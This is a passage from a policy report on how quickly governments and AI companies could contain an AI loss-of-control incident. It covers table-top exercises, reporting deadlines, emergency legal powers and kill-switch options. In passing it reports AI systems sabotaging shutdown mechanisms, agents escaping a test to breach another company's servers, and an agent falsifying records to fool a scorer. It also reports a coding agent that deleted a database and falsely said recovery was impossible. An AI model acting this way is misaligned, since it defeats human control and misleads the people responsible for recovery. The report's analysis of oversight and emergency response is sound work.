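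The indicators may also match too many incidents. By February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found documented examples of all seven. In one experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The coding system that wiped a company's production database also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery. Because such examples are so common, an official can infer very little from another one about whether an emergency has begun.

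The warning levels from 0 to 5 are meant to deal with this, partly by counting signs that occur together. Two indicators in the same system point to level 3, and three or more in a single case point to level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that at the critical levels AI may act too fast for people to contain it. By level 4, the systems may already be in use at scale. Most of the extra time the method could provide is therefore at the lower levels, where the evidence is weakest and disruptive measures are hardest to justify.

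The July incident also shows that the scale is ambiguous. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and the OpenAI agents were taking a test. But they also operated outside their intended limits and actively undermined safety mechanisms on a real company's servers, which is how the scale describes level 4. An official whose emergency powers began at level 3 could not have told from the scale alone whether she was allowed to use them.

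## What officials did in crisis exercises

Table-top exercises put people in that official's position and record what they do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran several AI exercises in which players had to respond without a plan written for the event. The closest to a loss of control is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

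*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the four runs. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor. Each run lasted two hours, had two turns and needed no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking control of factories. The agents had no known motive and didn't communicate.

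| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players are listed in the two government categories, and only the fourth run was made up entirely of players from those categories. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Much of the exercise therefore shows how policy analysts imagine a cabinet-level meeting. The findings that recurred in all four runs deserve more weight because the all-government group shared them.

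Players could not choose a response until they knew who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

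Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of military communications. If a plan authorised those measures for immediate use, officials could start before they had fully recognised what was happening, as Knight Capital's technicians could have done.

Deciding what to shut down was also difficult. All four groups wanted to disconnect machines that the attackers might have reached, but they didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown on that scale. To decide which infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which wasn't detailed enough. They also couldn't estimate the damage their emergency measures would do to the economy and society. Most of the answers would have to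 come from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them abroad.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Both wanted a communication plan, but neither reached agreement on what to ask people to do. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying robots and other connected machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the response needed. Officials could have this argument years before an incident, and it would take up time during almost any incident, fast or slow.

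One group noticed that a plan listing only names and telephone numbers would fail by the second turn, even if it was up to date. By then, the agents had probably compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials could not rely on ordinary channels to reach companies or allies.

Smith and colleagues report that three priorities emerged from the discussions: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Players wanted the plan because they would have to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down no matter who was behind the attack. They thought the United States had neither worked out how to do this nor built the means.

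The lack of means to respond is at least as serious as the lack of a written plan. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent that had spread as far as the one in the second turn, and a written plan alone would not have changed that.

The week between the turns is the part of the exercise that matters most for the argument from speed. During that week, someone other than the players completed the recognition step, and the players were then told that AI agents were responsible. Smith and colleagues also don't report how long each group took to agree on a measure, so the exercise provides no figure for any stage of the time budget.

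### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

A second set of exercises involved more people who make such decisions for a living. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, jointly developed three of them, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes what the officials did.

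In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public backing and funding, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download. The scenario involved misuse, not loss of control, so the exercises are only indirect evidence about loss of control. But in either case, officials would first see a rising number of cyberattacks and have to decide how serious they were.

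The players spent much of their time deciding whether a series of attacks was still a routine problem or had become a national crisis. They had no escalation threshold, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. OpenAI's staff had the same difficulty in real life that summer, after the alert of 27 June.

Using authority was partly a political problem. To act against FlowGPT's developer, ministers would have had to admit that the government had backed a dangerous product and accept the economic cost of damaging a national asset. Written decision rights would settle which minister may restrict the model, but wouldn't make that minister willing to do it. An escalation threshold that required action might make delay harder.

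The players also depended on the developer for information, because they had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently and the company chose what to share. A good contact list would have helped them reach the company sooner, but it would not have given them a reason to believe its answers. Players suggested using public funding and government purchasing as leverage to obtain more information. A government would have to write such disclosure terms into its contracts beforehand. The downloadable model then removed much of this leverage, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop criminals from using an equivalent.

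Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. Players wanted arrangements between governments that could take effect quickly, similar to the off-the-shelf agreements that Wilkinson and colleagues propose. The players disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. National agencies also couldn't decide what to protect first, because they had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, and more authority during the crisis would not have produced one.

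### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold exercises too, but they publish little about them. Curi's October 2026 Axios report, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, found that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. The cause might be a group of agents that escaped from an internal test, or a person misusing a model already available.

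An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that teams at the company discuss possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and that the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

Most of the planning Curi describes concerns politics in the weeks and months after an incident. The companies expect public anger and a rapid attempt in Congress to shut AI down. They are concentrating on educating members of Congress, and they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to. This planning is little evidence of how fast the companies could stop an agent. OpenAI's exercises may also cover the technical response, but the spokesperson didn't describe any scenario or result.

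### Tempo as a choice of the designers

An exercise cannot show how fast a real event would unfold, because its designers set the pace. RAND put a week between the two turns of its Robot Insurgency exercise. It could have chosen an hour or a year instead, and the players' actions would not have shown which interval was realistic.

In another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. A US company then announced that it already had AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, across six runs, players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would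 have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Players who believe time is short will ask for shortcuts, and it is circular to then cite their request as evidence that AI crises are fast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) comes close to this in its account of a crisis simulation that the institute held in Washington in April 2025. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The paper concludes that current crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. The players did struggle with ambiguity, but the script set the pace of events.

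The players' wish for a plan is weak evidence too. One of RAND's three research questions for Robot Insurgency was which playbooks (written procedures for a particular task) needed to be written. Note-takers recorded both the playbooks players requested and those their discussion only implied. This method will nearly always produce a list of missing plans. The requests also depend on the scenario. In Viral Uplift, a scenario about AI and biological threats from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players put disease surveillance and early warning first.

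Peter Huang, who took part in the Washington simulation, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events in it, but that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover all the possible threats.

Exercises can show which decisions stall. In both sets of RAND exercises, players lost time because they didn't know what was happening or who was behind it, depended on companies for information, and were unsure which systems to protect or disconnect. These problems recurred with different players in four countries, so the personalities in one group can't explain them.

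Some of the stalling may still be artificial, because the Robot Insurgency players had two hours, no preparation and no way to telephone an agency to ask which power stations were vulnerable. A real minister could call, although the agency might not know either. An exercise can also hide delays, because players can agree in one sentence to isolate a data centre, without having to find the person who has the keys or wait for a lawyer to approve the order.

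### Trials with and without a written plan

To find out whether a plan helps, researchers would have to give it to some groups and not others. No published AI exercise appears to have done this. Medical researchers have done it in simulated emergencies with checklists, which are short written plans for one kind of crisis.

*Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013) tested 17 operating-room teams in 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled half of its crises with checklists and half from memory. Every team did better with checklists, and the share of lifesaving steps missed across all teams was 6% with them and 23% without.

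*Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) found an even larger effect in a trial with on-duty staff at four hospitals. In 76 simulations of up to 15 minutes each, the median team carried out 39% of the recommended treatments without a checklist and 86% with one. Twelve of the 38 simulations without a checklist ended early because the team had run out of ideas, compared with four of the 38 with one. Doctors ordered the standard first treatments in nearly all the simulations, so the checklists mainly helped teams decide what to do when those treatments failed.

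These results support the premise that even trained people do worse when they improvise. But the emergency-department trial did not require teams to work out which emergency they faced. They knew that the diagnosis would be obvious, and an investigator picked the right checklist and put it on a large screen. A government facing odd network traffic would have to identify the problem and choose a plan without such help.

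A third trial tested checklists without that help. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) describes 100 simulations at 22 primary care centres in southern Sweden, where staff rarely see such emergencies. In 45 of them, the teams had checklists on wall posters and on the emergency trolley. Checklists made no significant difference to the speed of nine out of ten treatments. Teams left out at least one of the five required treatments in 36% of the simulations with checklists and 38% of those without.

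Much of the trouble was with equipment. Teams used adrenalin injectors wrongly on 28 of 37 occasions, and some couldn't find the glucose. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second, after staff had a chance to practise with their own equipment. The two scenarios involved different patients, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. All the teams had also attended a lecture on the same treatments just beforehand, which left less room for the checklists to improve their performance.

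In the primary care trial, 90% of the staff surveyed said they would use the checklists in a real case of the same kind, even though the checklists had barely changed what they did. This is the clearest reason to discount players' enthusiasm for a plan after an AI exercise, even when it is sincere.

Medicine also suits written plans better than AI loss of control does, because doctors have treated thousands of cardiac arrests and know which steps save lives, while nobody has yet handled a full loss of control. The trials are most informative about how people use a plan. In the emergency departments, one team member operated the checklist and everyone could see it. In the primary care centres, staff got a brief introduction to the posters and then had to remember that they were there. A loss-of-control plan kept in a ministry's files is more like the posters, because officials would have to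 remember that it exists.

A similar trial for AI would be feasible. The Hoover Institution ran an experimental series of crisis games on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, with more than 600 players since 2018. Teams of four to six acted as a national security cabinet, and facilitators followed a script so that each team had much the same experience. The series shows that researchers can standardise a crisis game well enough to compare teams, although it wasn't designed to compare those with a plan to those without one.

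RAND has had enough groups to test whether a plan helps players decide better or sooner. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of its AGI exercises in about a year, across nine scenarios. Smith and colleagues say that future players might receive ready-made playbooks and criticise them. This would improve the playbooks and show what players think of them, but it wouldn't show whether using them makes players' decisions better or faster.

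Four runs would be too few for a real comparison, because two groups with a plan would take the top two places by luck alone one time in six. With eight groups, four of them with a plan, the chance of a similar result falls to one in 70. Researchers would need to time each decision and judge whether it suited the facts. They should also give some groups a plan written for a different incident, to find out how long officials follow the wrong instructions before abandoning them.

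## How fast current laws and procedures would bring in decision-makers

Officials in the crisis exercises depended on AI companies to tell them what was happening. California and the European Union already have rules for reporting serious AI incidents, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Their deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, and even the shortest is longer than the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the AI Security Institute's simulated company network.

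### Reporting deadlines

The two state laws share much of their wording and apply to companies that train the largest AI models. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives these companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

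The EU's deadlines appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can choose to follow the code as one way to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Deadline | The clock starts when the company | Deadline for imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | discovers the incident | 24 hours |
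| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 24 hours |
| EU code, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | None |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | None |
| EU code, death | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | None |
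| EU code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement | None |

If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the state laws require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Neither law names the authority, so without a plan, staff would have to choose one during the emergency. A plan written in advance could name the authority and give its telephone number.

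A company can report an incident sooner than the law requires. OpenAI told the public about its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after making the connection. But a government can't count on companies to report early. If a company took the full 24 hours, the 12-hour response window in the worked example would close before officials heard anything. In the 10-day window, a report after 24 or 72 hours would leave plenty of time, but one after 15 days would come too late.

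The state laws also set no deadline for acting on a report. New York's office must review each report and may pass it on to other agencies. California's may do the same. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says that "reporting is not response" and notes that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to file the names and details of three contacts, who answer questions from the state office and other government bodies. Developers must renew this information every two years, or sooner if it changes materially. But the law doesn't require any of the three to answer at night or on weekends, when OpenAI's alerts about its agents arrived.

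Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter system for the United States. Companies would notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. Both sides would have designated contacts, with an emergency telephone line or a monitored e-mail address available around the clock. The agency would then coordinate containment if needed.

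Ortega took the deadline from other dangerous industries. US laboratories have 24 hours to report that an organism has escaped containment. Airlines must report an accident immediately. Nuclear power plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. This suggests that a one-hour deadline for the worst AI incidents would be strict but has precedent.

### When the clock starts

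All these deadlines run from the moment a company discovers, determines or becomes aware of something. They therefore shorten the time between the company recognizing it and the government learning of it, but they don't help the company recognize it sooner.

The July incident shows how much depends on the starting point. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to their own agents on 27 June, but didn't connect the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. Suppose a reporting rule had covered the incident, and OpenAI had used all the time available:

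| Deadline | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if the clock started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

The first internal data left Hugging Face on 11 July, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July. If the reporting period had started in June, every deadline except California's would have produced a report before any data left, but if it had started in July, even a 24-hour deadline would have been more than a week too late. Starting in June instead of July brings the report forward by 23 days, while shortening the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours brings it forward by only 14 days.

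New York's clock is harder to delay because it also starts when a company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company can't postpone it simply by not deciding whether one has. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of unauthorised access to a model's weights. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage.

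One part of the definition doesn't require harm. A company must report a model that deceives it to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. As far as METR could tell, the July agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, not staff. OpenAI could therefore plausibly have concluded in June, and perhaps even in July, that New York's rule didn't apply.

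The EU code fits the break-in better because its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks. It also applies when a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the breach. But OpenAI had no reason to suspect this until it knew that Hugging Face's attacker had used the same access keys as OpenAI's own agents.

Ortega's definition would catch incidents earlier. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, even if the event did no damage. Ortega acknowledges that companies would then have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. But the proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would exclude the research model behind most of the July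 attack.

A deadline that starts at discovery would not have brought in decision-makers quickly after Anthropic's test incidents, because at least 11 weeks passed before the company found the first one. Some existing duties address late discovery. The EU code commits companies to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media. New York's law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These duties might reveal a slow problem, but they are too slow for an agent that is already inside somebody's network.

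### OpenAI's half-hour rules

After July, OpenAI wrote rules for its own staff to respond to alerts within minutes. When its monitoring software detects concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

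If the two periods run one after the other, the pause comes an hour after the first sign. On 19 July, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert.

Under the new rule, staff would also need a reason to continue a test. On 27 June they let the test go on, apparently because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. If OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe, the new rule would have required them to pause the test, because agents really were probing the network and staff couldn't have dismissed the alert as false.

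Much of the system was unfinished when OpenAI described it:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Notification within 30 minutes | A goal |
| Pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | An expectation of staff |
| Escalation triggers graded by severity | In development |
| Written decision rights | Promised |
| Tools to halt tests across the whole company | In development |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page | In development |

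The severity triggers are to cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. Agents had done the first two by 27 June. For a fast response, these triggers are more useful than New York's definition because staff can check for them before anyone is hurt.

The decision rights will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment and approve a return to normal. OpenAI's early restart of its tests on 7 July shows why the decision to return to normal matters.

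Automatic termination would take effect if no one responded to an alert from the monitoring software, for example because the person paged was asleep. It would not help against activity that the software missed, and OpenAI was still extending its monitoring to all the work in which models use tools.

These rules cover OpenAI's own experiments on its own computers, where it can stop a run without asking anybody. The decisions on its list include notifying affected parties, but not governments. A company could therefore pause its agents within an hour and tell California 15 days later. The delay would be harmless if the pause worked. But if copies of the agent were already running elsewhere, officials would need the information much sooner, and the power to act on it.

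### Powers in Britain and the European Union

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in September 2025 that the British government lacked crisis powers. According to Burges Salmon, the centre also called the existing safeguards, which rely heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile". TIME reported that the crises the centre had in mind included a terrorist attack and the disruption of essential infrastructure.

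Early in 2026, two ministers answered questions in Parliament about preparations for loss of control. One question was whether the next National Risk Register, which informs the government's emergency planning, would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office on 25 February, Jarvis (2026) made no commitment. He said that the technology department's register of AI risks already included such scenarios, and that the national register treated AI as a "chronic risk".

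The government uses that term for medium- and long-term challenges, which implies that the risk develops slowly. That fits the gradual loss of human influence that Boudreaux and Moon describe. But an agent that breaks into networks over a weekend is an acute emergency, and a department that classifies AI as a long-term challenge has less reason to keep a duty officer ready for one.

The other question was directly about what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology department's written answer of 5 March, Narayan (2026) described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but named no coordinating mechanism. This is weak evidence that none existed, since a government may prefer not to publish its emergency arrangements, but a minister could have confirmed that a mechanism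 existed without giving details.

Narayan added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. After the Hugging Face break-in, a politician who had proposed a "kill-switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill wrote an opinion article for PoliticsHome urging the House of Lords to take up the amendment in the autumn.

The European Union has formally gone further. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an earlier evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these requests as binding and explains that the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

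Article 93 lets officials skip the dialogue, so it doesn't necessarily slow them down. But it sets no emergency timetable, and withdrawing a model from the market is a poor remedy if the model was never released. The Commission's enforcement powers also began only on 2 August 2026, almost three weeks after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had given the August date a year earlier.

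### What US agencies can order

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to an AI model at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, describes this as the first use of export controls against an AI model already in service.

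Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, and lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export." Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use that power.

The order also would not have stopped the agents in July, because it would have cut off customers, and OpenAI was running those agents for itself.

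Other general laws might reach further. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI, ranks them by likely usefulness. The more promising ones include export controls, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers economic measures against foreign threats. A section of the Communications Act that grants emergency powers over communications equipment ranks lower. But LawAI assessed these laws for routine oversight, and a law that lets officials demand test results may not let them stop a model the same day. LawAI thought a robust system of oversight would almost certainly require new legislation.

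Courts may reject an attempt to stretch an old law to a new use. A Lawfare article discusses whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply something it doesn't already produce. Some agencies have assumed it could, but the Act doesn't clearly authorize this. The Supreme Court recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on the principle that agencies need clear wording from Congress before they claim vast powers.

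A court might take weeks to overturn an order, and a short incident would be over by then. Legal doubt causes delays earlier, while a department's lawyers decide whether to approve the order and the company's lawyers decide whether to obey it.

A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would remove some of this doubt. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The first provision supports the second, because a shutdown order is of little use if the company has no technical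 means of carrying it out.

### AI in China's emergency system

China, by contrast, first added AI security incidents to its existing national emergency system and worked out the technical detail afterwards. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that a national standards committee, TC260, drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services by December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025.

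In principle, this design speeds up authorisation because officials can handle an AI incident with the same ranks, offices and procedures they use for a flood. American and European lawmakers began with a duty to report to a regulator, and did not specify who takes charge after that.

The Chinese approach also has weaknesses for this purpose. A guide for companies that offer AI services may work better for a chatbot that produces forbidden content than for an agent that has copied itself abroad. A general emergency system doesn't supply people who can read an agent's logs. No public record shows the system handling an AI loss of control, so its speed is untested, like that of other countries' systems.

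### Whether legal authority can be improvised

The 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed in days, is a fairer guide to what legislators can do under pressure than ordinary legislation, which is slow. New York passed its first version of the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced it, and companies' duties under the act begin in 2027. The EU allowed a year between the start of its rules for general-purpose AI and the start of enforcement. In both cases, legislators had no emergency to hurry them.

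The Commerce Department's order is stronger evidence against the claim that legal authority takes too long to improvise, because it required no new law. Four days after the order, Small Wars Journal was already describing the shutdown. It isn't public how long officials had spent preparing the order, so the case doesn't show that they could find and apply a suitable legal power within hours of an unexpected event.

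Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also gives ministers a general power to make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes the disruption of energy supplies or communications. An AI incident that cut off electricity could plausibly qualify. But the emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. An AI agent that has left its test environment but harmed nobody would probably not meet that condition, even though it is easiest to contain at this stage.

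General emergency powers therefore weaken one part of the argument for planning, the case for passing a law in advance. That law had a large value in the worked example on the assumption that the legislature would otherwise need 30 days. If an existing law is good enough, the improvised response again takes 20 hours, plus the time lawyers need, and much of that value disappears. Someone who thinks governments will always find a usable power in a severe crisis has a good reason to spend less on new legislation.

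The strength of that reason depends on where the agent is running. If a company offers the model to the public and is willing to obey, the June order shows that a legal power meant for other purposes can work, though the order affected far more than the foreign users it named. If the agent runs only inside the company, officials may do better to ask the company to stop it than to order it to, since the company usually wants to stop it too. The hardest case is an agent on rented computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, as in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, where officials had no quick, lawful way to cut off the electricity.

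Powers borrowed from existing laws also need preparation, though much less than a new statute does. Government lawyers could match each containment measure to the law that best supports it and draft the order, leaving blanks for the company and the date. These drafts would be a domestic version of Chatham House's off-the-shelf international agreements. A small team might finish the work in a few months. The team would also learn which measures have no legal basis while there is still time to ask a legislature for one.

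## Which technical options can be prepared in advance

What a draft order can achieve also depends on the controls engineers have already built. If Anthropic had had a tool to identify foreign users, it could have obeyed the Commerce Department's June order without cutting off everyone else.

Responders can intervene at many points, from one running program to the networks that link continents. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, lists what an official has to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Nobody can know in advance where an incident will come from, but officials can collect contact details for the people who control each measure, and test the measures, years earlier.

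### Stopping a workload and withdrawing credentials

The smallest measure is to stop a single job running on a computer, such as one test of one agent. The developer can do this, and so can a customer who started the job on rented machines. Ending a known job should take seconds or minutes. Finding every job involved in the incident takes longer. In July, OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last version of its research model. It is therefore useful to prepare an up-to-date record of which models run where, and a control that can stop all of them.

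The damage from pausing training is mostly lost work. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Such pauses are expensive for OpenAI, but hospitals and banks don't depend on training runs.

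A slightly larger measure is to withdraw an agent's credentials, the passwords and access keys that let it into other systems. The developer, the cloud provider or the owner of the other system can do this, again within minutes if they know which keys to cancel. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a tool for this that MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, already sells. An operator can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account, and the tool then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

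Cancelling an agent's keys works best if every agent has its own keys and somebody keeps a list of them. If an agent shares a key with the payroll system, cancelling the key also stops the payroll.

The AI Kill Switch Act would legally require some of this preparation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and a company that defied a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. An order would require either a loss-of-control event or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Congressman Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill, said the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the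 order in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A plan would therefore need after-hours phone numbers for all three officials.

The bill was still a proposal in mid-November 2026, and the duty would have limits even if the bill became law. A developer can stop a model on its own computers but may have no control over a copy it has licensed to another firm, as in Colgan and colleagues' scenario.

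### Chips, data centres and electricity

A switch could also be built into the hardware. In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence, so that refusing a licence would cut off an AI system's computing. A chip with a weekly licence could keep running for up to seven days after a refusal. Hourly licences would shorten that delay but might halt harmless work whenever the licensing service failed. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but need better protection against tampering, and that CNAS wants countries with access to such chips to coordinate so that all cutting-edge ones have the mechanism. Refusing a licence would not stop chips already in use that lack the mechanism.

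Shutting down a whole data centre is the job of the company that operates it. Colgan and colleagues place this fourth on a ladder of six responses that runs from monitoring to cutting grid power. If the operator refuses or doesn't answer, a court can order the shutdown, but that takes time. The operator can prepare by agreeing on how to verify that an order is genuine, and by recording which other customers use the building, since shutting down the agent this way would also cut off their service.

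Cutting the grid connection is physically quick. In 2026, data centres in Virginia with more than 3 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid in seconds. Owens (2026) cites this event in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* and calls for rules on how data centres behave. Three gigawatts is roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors, and a grid has to absorb the sudden surplus. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) expects mandatory rules to keep data centres connected during disturbances. A planned shutdown would need coordination with the grid operator to avoid causing a disturbance of its own.

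Data centres can also keep running without the grid. Colgan and colleagues found two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection failed. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators to leave more electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes on-site generation becoming a permanent supply instead of a backup. Ordering only the electricity company to cut power is therefore likely to achieve less each year, and a plan that relies on cutting power has to include whoever controls the generators.

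The essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* still argues for power as a lever, because a site using hundreds of megawatts can't move the way software can. This is persuasive for training the largest models. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites where an agent could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect.

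### Cutting network links

Cutting network links contains an agent without switching off its computers. Companies that carry internet traffic, the exchanges where their networks meet, and operators of shared data centres can all do this. Measures can range from blocking one address to separating many networks from one another.

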